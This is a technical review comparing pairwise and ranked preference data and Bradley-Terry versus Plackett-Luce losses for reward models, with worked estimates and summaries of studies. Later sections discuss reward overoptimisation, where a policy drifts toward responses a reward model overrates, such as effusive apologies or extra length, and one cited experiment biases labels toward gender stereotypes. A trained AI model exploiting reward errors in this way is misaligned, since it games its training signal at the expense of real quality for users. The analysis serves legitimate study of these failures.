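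Experts took 45 to 50 minutes on average to rank three long research reports written by AI systems, according to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026). The five experts read each report, then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. At their average pay of $31 an hour, each ranking cost about $23 to $26.

A ranking of three is worth 2.33 pairs, so pairs would be a more efficient use of the expert's time here if each took less than about 20 minutes to judge. If the time per report stayed the same, a pair would take 30 to 33 minutes and the ranking would be clearly more efficient. But constant time per report is an assumption. To choose between the two, a developer would need a study that timed the same people on pairs and on full rankings of the same long model responses, and none of the studies discussed here did that.

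In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people compare whole groups of videos of a simulated robot. Experts recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than with single pairs. But one choice between groups can imply several preferences, so the count overstates the extra information.

### Choosing only the best and the worst

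In best-worst scaling, the labeller picks the best and worst items from a small set, usually of four. This determines the order of five of the six pairs and leaves only the middle two items unordered. By the same count as before, it is worth 2.83 pairs, exactly one less than the full ranking. The middle two are often the closest in quality, so leaving them unordered may be worthwhile. It gives more information per hour than a full ranking if it saves more than about a quarter of the time.

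*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for best-worst choices. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either by rating each on a nine-point scale or by choosing the most positive and most negative of four. The researchers split the judgments at random into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two sets. With equal numbers of annotations, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices needed only 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider on difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

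However, one best-worst annotation covers four terms and one rating covers a single term, so equal numbers of each may not take equal time. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), four linguists labelled sentences for workplace bias. They took about 25 seconds to assign a sentence to a category and, by their own estimate, 60 seconds to judge a set of four. If that ratio of 2.4 held for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms, 30% as many annotations would take 72% as long, which is still an advantage over ratings but a much smaller one.

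The linguists' total time rose more than expected from the ratio, from about 45 minutes to 3.5 hours for 107 sentences. Best-worst scaling normally puts every item into several overlapping sets to place all items on one scale. A developer training a reward model doesn't need overlapping sets, since the responses to one prompt can form a single set.

Neither study included pairs or full rankings, so the results support comparing items over rating them, but they don't show whether lists are better than pairs. The judgments were also easier than those in RLHF. In *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), individual ratings of the sentiment of product reviews had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement that runs up to 1) of 0.74. When people rated chatbot replies in the same way, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3.

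The same researchers asked people to judge sets of four reviews either by clicking buttons for the best and worst or by dragging all four up and down a vertical bar. The buttons gave less variable results and fewer outliers. Dragging may not be the only cause of the difference, because the bar also let people show how far apart the reviews were. Still, a poor ranking interface could cancel some of the benefit of asking for rankings.

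### Agreement on longer lists

Agreement rates for pairs and rankings are hard to compare. Two people who guess at random will agree on half of all pairs, but they will give the same ranking of three responses only 17% of the time and the same ranking of four only 4% of the time. Neighbouring responses are also closer in quality in longer rankings. If responses are spread evenly over a range of quality, two random ones are on average a third of the range apart, while neighbours are a fifth of the range apart in a list of four and an eighth in a list of seven. Labellers will disagree more often about responses this close, even if they are just as careful, and the Plackett-Luce model already allows for that.

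Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement between their experts. Their survey of similar benchmarks lists 68% for OpenScholar and 84% for ResearchQA, and classes both as using pairwise preferences. The gap is weak evidence against rankings, because the questions, reports and labellers all differed.

A ranking can lose much of its information if a long list makes the labeller less careful. Suppose she picks the better of two similar responses 75% of the time when she sees them alone, but 70% of the time when they are part of a list. The score gap implied by her choices shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. Information falls roughly with the square of that ratio, to about 59%, so her ranking of four responses gives as much information as 2.3 pairs instead of 3.83. If she drops to 65%, it gives as much as 1.2 pairs, and ranking is worthwhile only if it takes hardly longer than judging a single pair.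 A loss of care that lowers agreement only slightly can therefore matter as much as a doubling of the time. To detect it, a researcher would have to show the same two responses both alone and inside a list.

### Ties

A labeller who has to produce a strict order must rank even responses that she finds equally good. Liu and colleagues object to this because ties are common in ranking data. If she breaks ties at random, the harm is limited, because a reward model that gives both responses the same score predicts that each is equally likely to be ranked higher. But she may break ties by habit, for example in favour of the longer response or the one at the top of the screen. The reward model can then learn to give longer responses higher scores. Screen position isn't part of the model's input, but if responses from one source usually came first, the model can learn to favour that source's style.

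Some labellers avoid a forced choice when they can. Every interface in Ou and colleagues' study had an "I don't know" option. In the summary task, people who had to give a strict ranking chose that option about six times as often as those who could declare ties, according to the fitted model. In the photo task they chose it about twice as often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Allowing ties brings a different problem, because people differ in what they count as a tie. In the pairwise aesthetic judgments collected for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group. The tie rate in *HREF* was 4.9%, so ties need not make up much of the data.

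The developer then has to decide how to handle ties, because neither loss for full rankings does so in its basic form. Tied pairs are easy to drop from the all-pairs loss, but this exaggerates the remaining preferences. Counting each tie as half a win for each response avoids the distortion. If 40% of labellers prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% call a tie, the odds for A are 1.22 with half wins and 1.33 with the ties dropped.

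### Rankings made by language models

Much preference data now comes from language models instead of people. In the Nectar dataset, for example, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Boredom isn't a concern with a model, and ranking a list saves more than it does with people. One call can rank seven responses, while separate comparisons need 21 calls, or 42 if each pair is run in both orders. With 42 calls, the model processes each response twelve times instead of once.

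Liu and colleagues used an expensive method to label their own training data. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and had an 11-billion-parameter model, trained on human preferences, compare every pair. They then labeled each response with its average probability of winning. This produces an order even if some of the comparisons form a cycle, and near-ties appear as nearly equal averages. A ranking generated in one call hides near-ties, and its lack of cycles doesn't show that the model's judgments are consistent.

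Another risk with a list is that the model favours certain positions. If being listed first adds one point to a response's score, the first of two equally good responses will win 73% of the time. In a list of seven, the first response is in six of the 21 implied pairs, and all six are biased in its favour.

Shuffling the responses for each prompt prevents the worst outcome, in which one source always comes first and the reward model learns to favour its style, but it doesn't correct the individual labels. Suppose one response is truly one point better than another, and the pair is shown in random order with the same one-point bonus for first place. The better response wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. That averages 69%, compared with 73% without the position effect, so the reward model would learn a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. Position effects therefore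 still add noise to the labels after shuffling, as careless labelling would.

Two checks can directly test the reliability of rankings in a dataset like Nectar. One is to have the model rank the same seven responses again, presented in a different order, and count how many of the 21 pairwise preferences change. The other is to compare the list with separate pairwise calls, each made in both orders. If the pairwise calls agree with each other but not with the list, the length of the list probably caused the disagreement. If the model's preference reverses when the two responses swap places, it can't separate those responses reliably in either format.

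Rankings can be consistent without being accurate. In Hwang and colleagues' study, an automated judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, not far below the experts' 55.0% agreement with one another. The judge graded each report separately against a set of criteria, so position in a list could not affect its grades. Its errors and the experts' disagreements had other causes, and a better way of collecting rankings would not have removed them.

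## Reward models for text trained on rankings

To show that rankings help, a study of text reward models needs a matched pairwise arm, which is a second reward model that differs in only one respect. To test the loss, researchers would train both models on the same rankings, one with the Plackett-Luce loss and the other with the all-pairs loss. To test the data, they would use the all-pairs loss for both models but spend the same labelling time on rankings for one and separate pairs for the other. Developers have trained text reward models on rankings since at least 2022, but usually to build a better assistant, so the pairwise arm is often missing or differs in more than one respect.

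### InstructGPT and the shuffled comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings, which it used to collect comparisons faster. Labellers saw four to nine responses to a prompt, scored each one from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the set from best to worst. The dataset covered 33,000 training prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and took one response at a time as input. OpenAI trained it with the all-pairs loss, leaving out ties.

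When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned details of its training examples that didn't help with new ones. They then kept all the comparisons from each prompt together as a single batch element and averaged the loss over them. The model no longer overfitted, and they reported "much improved" validation accuracy.

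Shuffling the comparisons from a ranking can make a reward model overfit. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, with the top one winning all of its comparisons and the bottom one losing all of its own. After shuffling, the top response turns up in about eight different batches, and each time the training step raises its score. After the first few, the model can lower its loss just by recognising the text, perhaps from an unusual phrase, and giving it a high score again, which helps only with other comparisons that contain the same response. One pass over the comparisons is therefore much like eight passes over the responses, and InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one pass over the data.

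Grouping the comparisons removes the repetition. The model scores each of the nine responses once, the loss compares all 36 pairs of scores, and a single update follows. The model has not trained on any of these responses before, so it cannot have memorised them. Grouping also takes less compute, because the model processes each response once instead of eight times.

Shuffling comparisons can also change the number of updates. InstructGPT's batches held 64 prompts, so one pass over 33,000 prompts takes about 516 updates. If every list had nine responses, shuffled comparisons in batches of 64 would take about 18,600. InstructGPT used Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates to a similar size whatever the size of the gradient, so at the same learning rate more updates generally move the model further. A developer who shuffles comparisons without retuning may therefore move the model much further,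 as well as repeating the data.

Researchers can easily mistake the gain from grouping a prompt's responses for a benefit of listwise training. The Plackett-Luce loss is computed from the scores of all the responses at once, so it groups them automatically. A Bradley-Terry baseline doesn't, and training code that expects one pair per row will normally shuffle the pairs. If the Plackett-Luce model then performs better, the researcher may credit the loss with a gain that grouped pairs would also have produced. The baseline has to use grouped pairs to rule this out.

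InstructGPT's batching result does not test whether rankings work better than pairs, since both runs used the same rankings and the same kind of loss. But the paper's accuracy figures limit how large a listwise effect could be on data like these. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of preferences from labellers in the training groups and 69.6% from labellers in the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

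A reward model cannot match two people who disagree, so that agreement rate limits its accuracy, provided that the rate comes from similar comparisons. If labellers always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is also 72.6%. If all pairs are equally hard, each labeller sides with the majority 83.6% of the time, and a model that always did so would reach the same figure. Better data or a better loss could therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points on this test.

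### Two reward models with a list loss

Starling is probably the best-known text reward model trained with a Plackett-Luce loss. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained it on Nectar's seven-way rankings and released it in late 2023. They then used it to train an existing chat model, OpenChat 3.5, whose score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. This before-and-after comparison shows that the whole method worked, but not how much the loss contributed. GPT-4 also made the rankings in Nectar, so the benchmark favours a policy that has learned GPT-4's preferences.

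The Starling researchers also report that their listwise loss did better than pairwise training. This comparison is fair if the pairwise model learned from the same rankings, with all 21 pairs from each prompt in the same batch. For lists of seven, the all-pairs loss extracts 89% as much information as the Plackett-Luce loss, so a large gap would suggest that something else also differed, most likely the batching.

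*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses the same loss for a much smaller reward model. This linear model has 89 weights, one for each item in a rubric based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. An item might measure how far a response overstates its certainty. The model that the researchers intend to train scores each response on every item and also ranks the responses. To rank them, it reads the constitution, picks the best response, and then repeatedly picks the best of those that remain. The Plackett-Luce model describes this same process, so the loss fits the data unusually well.

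The researchers built each list so that its responses had real differences. For a harmful request, they combined two existing answers with a toned-down rewrite and a refusal. For a request for feedback on a piece of writing, they had the model write one answer for each rating from 1 to 5. The fit for each base model uses 800 rankings, with about 200 rankings for each list length of two, four, five and nine responses.

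By a rough calculation, the choice of loss would matter little here. Under the formulas for equally good responses, the 800 rankings carry about as much information as 4,500 separate pairs with the Plackett-Luce loss and 4,100 with the all-pairs loss, so using the all-pairs loss would make the errors in the weights about 5% larger. The choice of model to make the rankings and score the rubric had a more visible effect. With Gemma 3 12B or Qwen3 14B, the rubric reward's ordering of answers to harmful requests agreed with those of five neural reward models about as closely as theirs agreed with one another. With GPT-OSS 20B, its rank correlations with those models were only 0.35 to 0.45.

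In one of the study's experiments, the researchers altered a growing share of the labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained the rubric reward and the five neural reward models on the altered labels. The neural models, which used the Bradley-Terry loss, largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric reward passed on much less of it. The choice of loss cannot explain this difference, because the job lists contained only two responses each, and with two responses the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry losses are identical. The most likely explanation is that the rubric reward can only use the qualities that its items measure.

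The study's main experiments change the weights on rubric items and keep the loss fixed. The researchers also trained the policies to imitate the highest-scoring response in each prepared set, without reinforcement learning. A different loss could affect those policies only by changing which response scored highest.

### What open reward models use

Most open reward models still learn from pairs or from ratings of single responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular approaches: training on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and regression, in which the model learns to predict a labeller's rating of a single response. The paper's own model, which combined the two, topped the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of reward models, in October 2024. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, another leading model of that year, used regression.

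Pairs are still the normal format in 2026. *From Constitutions to Control* compares its rubric reward with open models, from older baselines to the current frontier, including three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2 and the 27-billion-parameter QRM-Gemma-2. When the researchers trained these models further, they used the Bradley-Terry loss for all of them.

Developers sometimes have lists but discard most of the information in them. UltraFeedback has four scored responses for each of 64,000 prompts. As Wang and colleagues recount, a widely known conversion from 2023 kept one pair per prompt, matching the response with the highest average score against one of the other three, chosen at random. If the order of the scores behaves like a Plackett-Luce ranking, this choice doesn't bias the reward model, but it keeps only one pair's worth of information out of a possible 3.83. A reward model trained on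 the full lists would have an advantage over one trained on these pairs, but most of that advantage would disappear if the pairwise model could use all six pairs.

NVIDIA shortened the lists in its datasets from four responses per prompt in HelpSteer to two in HelpSteer2. Both datasets have about 10,000 prompts, but one person rated each response in HelpSteer, while at least three rated each one in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues regard HelpSteer as too noisy to teach a reward model fine differences. Adding raters reduces that noise, but giving the same rater more responses to score doesn't.

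### How far a change of loss moves a reward model

Well-controlled studies of other losses give some idea of how large a listwise effect might be. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Training on ratings and training on preferences could therefore use the same prompts and responses, with labels collected for each. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The researchers trained reward models starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories and averages the category scores.

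They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version ignores the strength of a preference. The margin version asks the better response to win by the labelled strength m, which runs from 1 to 3:

L(margin) = −log σ(s_A − s_B − m)

The scaled version multiplies the loss by m instead, as if a strong preference appeared in the data several times:

L(scaled) = −m × log σ(s_A − s_B)

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
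|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |

When trained from scratch, the best versions of the two approaches differ by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that data format and training method matter little, as long as the method uses all the information in the labels. The 1.2-point gain from scaling supports this, since it comes from preference strengths that the plain loss discards. But the margin loss uses the same strengths and gains nothing, so access to the information isn't enough.

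Training on only one pair per ranked list would be like ignoring preference strength in pairwise data, since both discard available information. The all-pairs loss already uses nearly all the information in a ranking, so switching to Plackett-Luce should help less than switching to the scaled loss did.

Even a difference of 1.2 points is close to the noise in this experiment. With about 3,000 test pairs and accuracy near 92%, the choice of test pairs alone gives a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also picked the learning rate and the checkpoint by RewardBench score, so each figure is the best of up to a dozen scores. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the best model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This 0.4-point drop could be due to the overlap or to chance, but it is larger than the difference between the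 two approaches.

The average also combines gains in some categories with a decline in another. Scaling raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5% on hard chat comparisons and from 90.5% to 93.2% on safety, but lowered it from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning. With a different mix of test questions, the plain loss could have had the higher average.

Cleaning the labels had as much effect as changing the loss. For the main dataset, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. The best model scored 93.7 with both steps, 92.7 when they kept all the pairs, and 92.3 when they also used every judgment.

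The choice of loss made even less difference to the policies. Wang and colleagues trained three policies directly on the pairs, with objectives that correspond to the three Bradley-Terry losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, the policies scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of almost three points. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm had a much larger effect. With the same reward model, PPO scored 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that sampled four responses per prompt, scored 85.0.

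Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested the effect of changing the loss over a much wider range of conditions, in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the language model that wrote the responses, the dataset, the number of judgments, the rate of wrong labels and how responses were chosen for comparison, and repeated each set-up with five random seeds. To make so many runs practical, they trained small reward models on fixed embeddings of the text. An existing reward model replaced the labellers and made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality.

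The alternative to Bradley-Terry was an ordinary classifier. It is trained on single responses labeled "won" or "lost", with no information about the opponent, and its confidence that a response won serves as the score. To test each reward model, the researchers generated 500 responses to a prompt, took the highest-scoring one, and measured its true quality with the model that had supplied the labels.

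Which loss performed better depended on the label noise. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the classifier lost less accuracy and overtook Bradley-Terry. At a moderate noise level, the classifier also did better for every number of judgments from 5,000 to 40,000. InstructGPT's agreement rate implies that between 16% and 27% of individual judgments go against the majority, so human labels may well fall in the range where the classifier did better. The result of comparing Plackett-Luce with all-pairs at one noise level could likewise reverse at another.

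The classifier's success is surprising because the simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The Bradley-Terry loss should then be the most efficient choice given enough data, according to statistical theory. Either 40,000 judgments were too few for the small networks, or the theory's other assumptions failed. The argument for Plackett-Luce over all-pairs relies on the same kind of theory, so Plackett-Luce's predicted advantage might not appear even if labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model.

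Some features of the set-up favour the classifier. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. This test therefore doesn't penalise a loss that gets the order right but the gaps wrong. The reward models also couldn't change how they represented the text, as a full-sized reward model can.

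The choice of responses also had a large effect. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and built pairs either from the two in the middle or from the best and the worst. Training on the middle pairs often produced a nearly useless reward model, while pairs of the best and worst worked well. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps about as small as those in the middle pairs. Ranking more responses from the same source doesn't solve this by itself, because two random members of a list differ in quality, on average, as much as two responses in a random pair.

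These results suggest that changing the loss alone would have a small effect. Suppose a reward model trained on all the pairs from lists of nine is five points below its best possible accuracy, only because it lacks data. The Plackett-Luce loss would improve accuracy as much as about 14% more data. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the amount of data, switching to this loss gains 0.6 points. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount, the gain is 0.3 points. With lists of four, the gain is about half as large. A single run on RewardBench could not reliably detect any of these differences.

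Li and colleagues found a drop of 3.4 points when they split rankings into pairs, which is well above this estimate, but their model also had to infer the criterion behind each ranking.

Collecting rankings instead of pairs could help more. Under the same assumptions, replacing each pair with a ranking of four responses and training on all six pairs would gain between 2.4 and 3.6 points, ignoring the extra labelling time. On the earlier estimates of that time, the gain falls to between 1.0 and 1.8 points if labellers can remember the responses as they sort them, and disappears if they have to reread the responses for every comparison.

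## Why reward-model accuracy does not settle policy quality

The estimates above, from a few tenths of a point to a few points, are gains in held-out accuracy. These gains matter only if they lead to better policies, and a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. Held-out accuracy is an average over responses collected before reinforcement learning began, but during training the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

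Suppose one response in a thousand contains an effusive apology, and the reward model gives any such response its top score even though the response is poor. About 0.2% of random pairs include one, so the error lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A developer who samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling) will select an apology 1.6% of the time, and with 1,000 samples this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further, because each update makes apologies more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar error in a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

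### How far training can go

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model played the labeller, and its score counted as true quality. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments and optimised policies against them. True quality rose, peaked and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

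best-of-N: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β was smaller for larger ones. Two reward models can therefore produce policies of similar quality early in training and very different quality later. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. Lowering β by a tenth raises the peak to 2.13 and moves it to a KL divergence of 35. At a KL divergence of 4, the same change improves quality by only 4%, which could easily go unnoticed in a short training run.

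Plain noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. If the errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality itself, half of every gain in score would be a gain in quality, so quality would keep rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that independent errors do not cause overoptimisation if very large errors are rare enough. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse in the direction the policy is moving. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops improving the answers.

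They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Held-out loss depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so it may be a better guide than accuracy. Comparing a Plackett-Luce model with an all-pairs model this way requires evaluating both with the same loss.

More preference data raised peak quality, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation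 in peak quality. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), but one based on the square root of M fitted much worse (80.3%).

A curve this flat limits what rankings can add. If a developer replaces 75,000 pairs with 75,000 rankings of four responses, and each ranking is worth 3.83 pairs here too, peak quality rises by about a fifth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Choosing Plackett-Luce over all-pairs accounts for only about 1% of that total. The rise may be smaller, because the upper bound in the theory depends on how many different responses the labellers saw, and a ranking of four covers no more responses than two pairs. If each ranking counts as only two pairs, the rise is about a tenth of the total. These estimates are extrapolated from an experiment that used only pairs and selected or reweighted responses from the starting model instead of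 training policies.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every response correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. The scores then give little signal about which of those responses to make more likely. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles that time.

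The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All scores were put on a common scale so that a reward model could not gain variance just by using bigger numbers.

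| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

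The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one trained reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses.

Those correlations rest on six reward models, and the squeezed one, which has perfect accuracy, is an extreme outlier. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among them. The advantage of high variance also fades. With longer training against a learned reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given quality at a lower KL divergence.

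High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and its scores rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise to match. It also had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the four, 65.4%. The reward model that worked best differed from one policy to another.

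### What benchmark scores predict

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measurements of a reward model best predict how people judge the policy trained with it. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days, then compared the results with measurements of the reward models from a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

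In one study of nine reward models, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of policy quality. The correlation reached 0.80 when the accuracy measure gave most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the 0.80 came from a search through many measures.

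Reward-model accuracy on other material could be misleading about policy quality. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. On questions with checkable answers, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the 7-billion version. Yet the policy trained with the larger model scored 1173 on the Arena scale, below both the smaller model's policy (1204) and Llama before any of this training (1178).

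The training method also made accuracy more likely to predict policy quality. Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and the researchers paired that response with another of the 16. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a reinforcement learning stage. The choice of pairs depended only on the order of the scores, so the gaps between scores could not affect training. The reward model also never had to score new responses from the policy, which it might have misjudged.

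RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, tests whether a reward model picks the one correct response out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found a correlation of 0.87. But best-of-16 sampling is a mild form of optimisation. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 1.8 nats, so rare reward-model errors have few chances to appear.

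Under PPO, by contrast, the benchmark score mattered only up to a certain level. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones, averaging about 60. If 19 points of accuracy made so little difference, the fraction of a point expected from a change of loss would have no detectable effect on the policy. However, the study reports the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A reward model whose policy peaks and then collapses is judged by the peak, so this test may hide differences in overoptimisation.

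Some reward models with top benchmark scores did badly in PPO because they started from a different version of Llama than the policy or were trained on a different mix of prompts. Compatibility with the policy mattered more than accuracy, which is another reason to keep the base model fixed when comparing losses.

Two papers from 2026 also found weak links between accuracy and policy quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that some ranking errors do no harm in training and proposes versions of accuracy that account for this. These versions usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *R-Align* studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained.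 The accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76%, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but the accuracies of two reward models that differ only in their loss would probably be even closer together.

### What a list loss could change

None of these experiments compared a list loss with a pairwise one. Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes two of the Starling reward models, but neither was among the nine used to train policies. The evidence can still show which effects of a list loss, besides accuracy, would be worth looking for.

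Errors in ranking the best responses are the most clearly linked to policy quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses reward models that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. When the reward model reversed the best responses, the policy looked acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapsed as training continued. The researchers conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide reinforcement learning well.

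This doesn't make Plackett-Luce the obvious choice, because it can penalise swapping responses at the top of a list less than swapping them at the bottom, as in the earlier example with four responses. A trained policy can also go well beyond the top of a labelled list, to responses that no labeller has ranked. The best of four random responses from the starting model is, on average, better than only 80% of what that model writes, and the best of nine is better than 90%.

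**The order of close responses** matters especially under GRPO, because the responses in a group may be similar. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives a group with tiny differences as much weight as one with large differences. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and true quality in a group has a standard deviation of 1, then 80% of the variance in scores comes from true quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.25, only 20% does, and GRPO magnifies the errors along with the real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the same effect mathematically. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality and diversity of responses.

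This evidence links noisy scores to worse policies, but it doesn't show that a listwise loss would reduce the noise. If labellers order the lower-ranked responses carelessly, a loss over the full ranking could add noise.

Razin and colleagues showed that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy improves. A loss can change the spread by multiplying every gap between scores by the same factor, or by widening some gaps relative to others. Scaling all gaps equally has no effect on GRPO's normalised scores, called advantages.

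Suppose a reward model gives four responses in a group scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.118. If another reward model gives them 4, 2, 0 and −2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.236, but every advantage is the same. The usual GRPO objective, which *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives in full, keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage, so the penalty doesn't reintroduce the difference in scale.

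Under PPO with a fixed KL penalty, the scale does matter. The policy that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

Doubling the scores is therefore the same as halving β. If the starting model finds all four responses equally likely and β is 1, the two reward models lead to these results:

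| Scores | GRPO advantages | Best policy under the PPO objective | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.44 |
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 86%, 12%, 2%, 0.2% | 0.93 |

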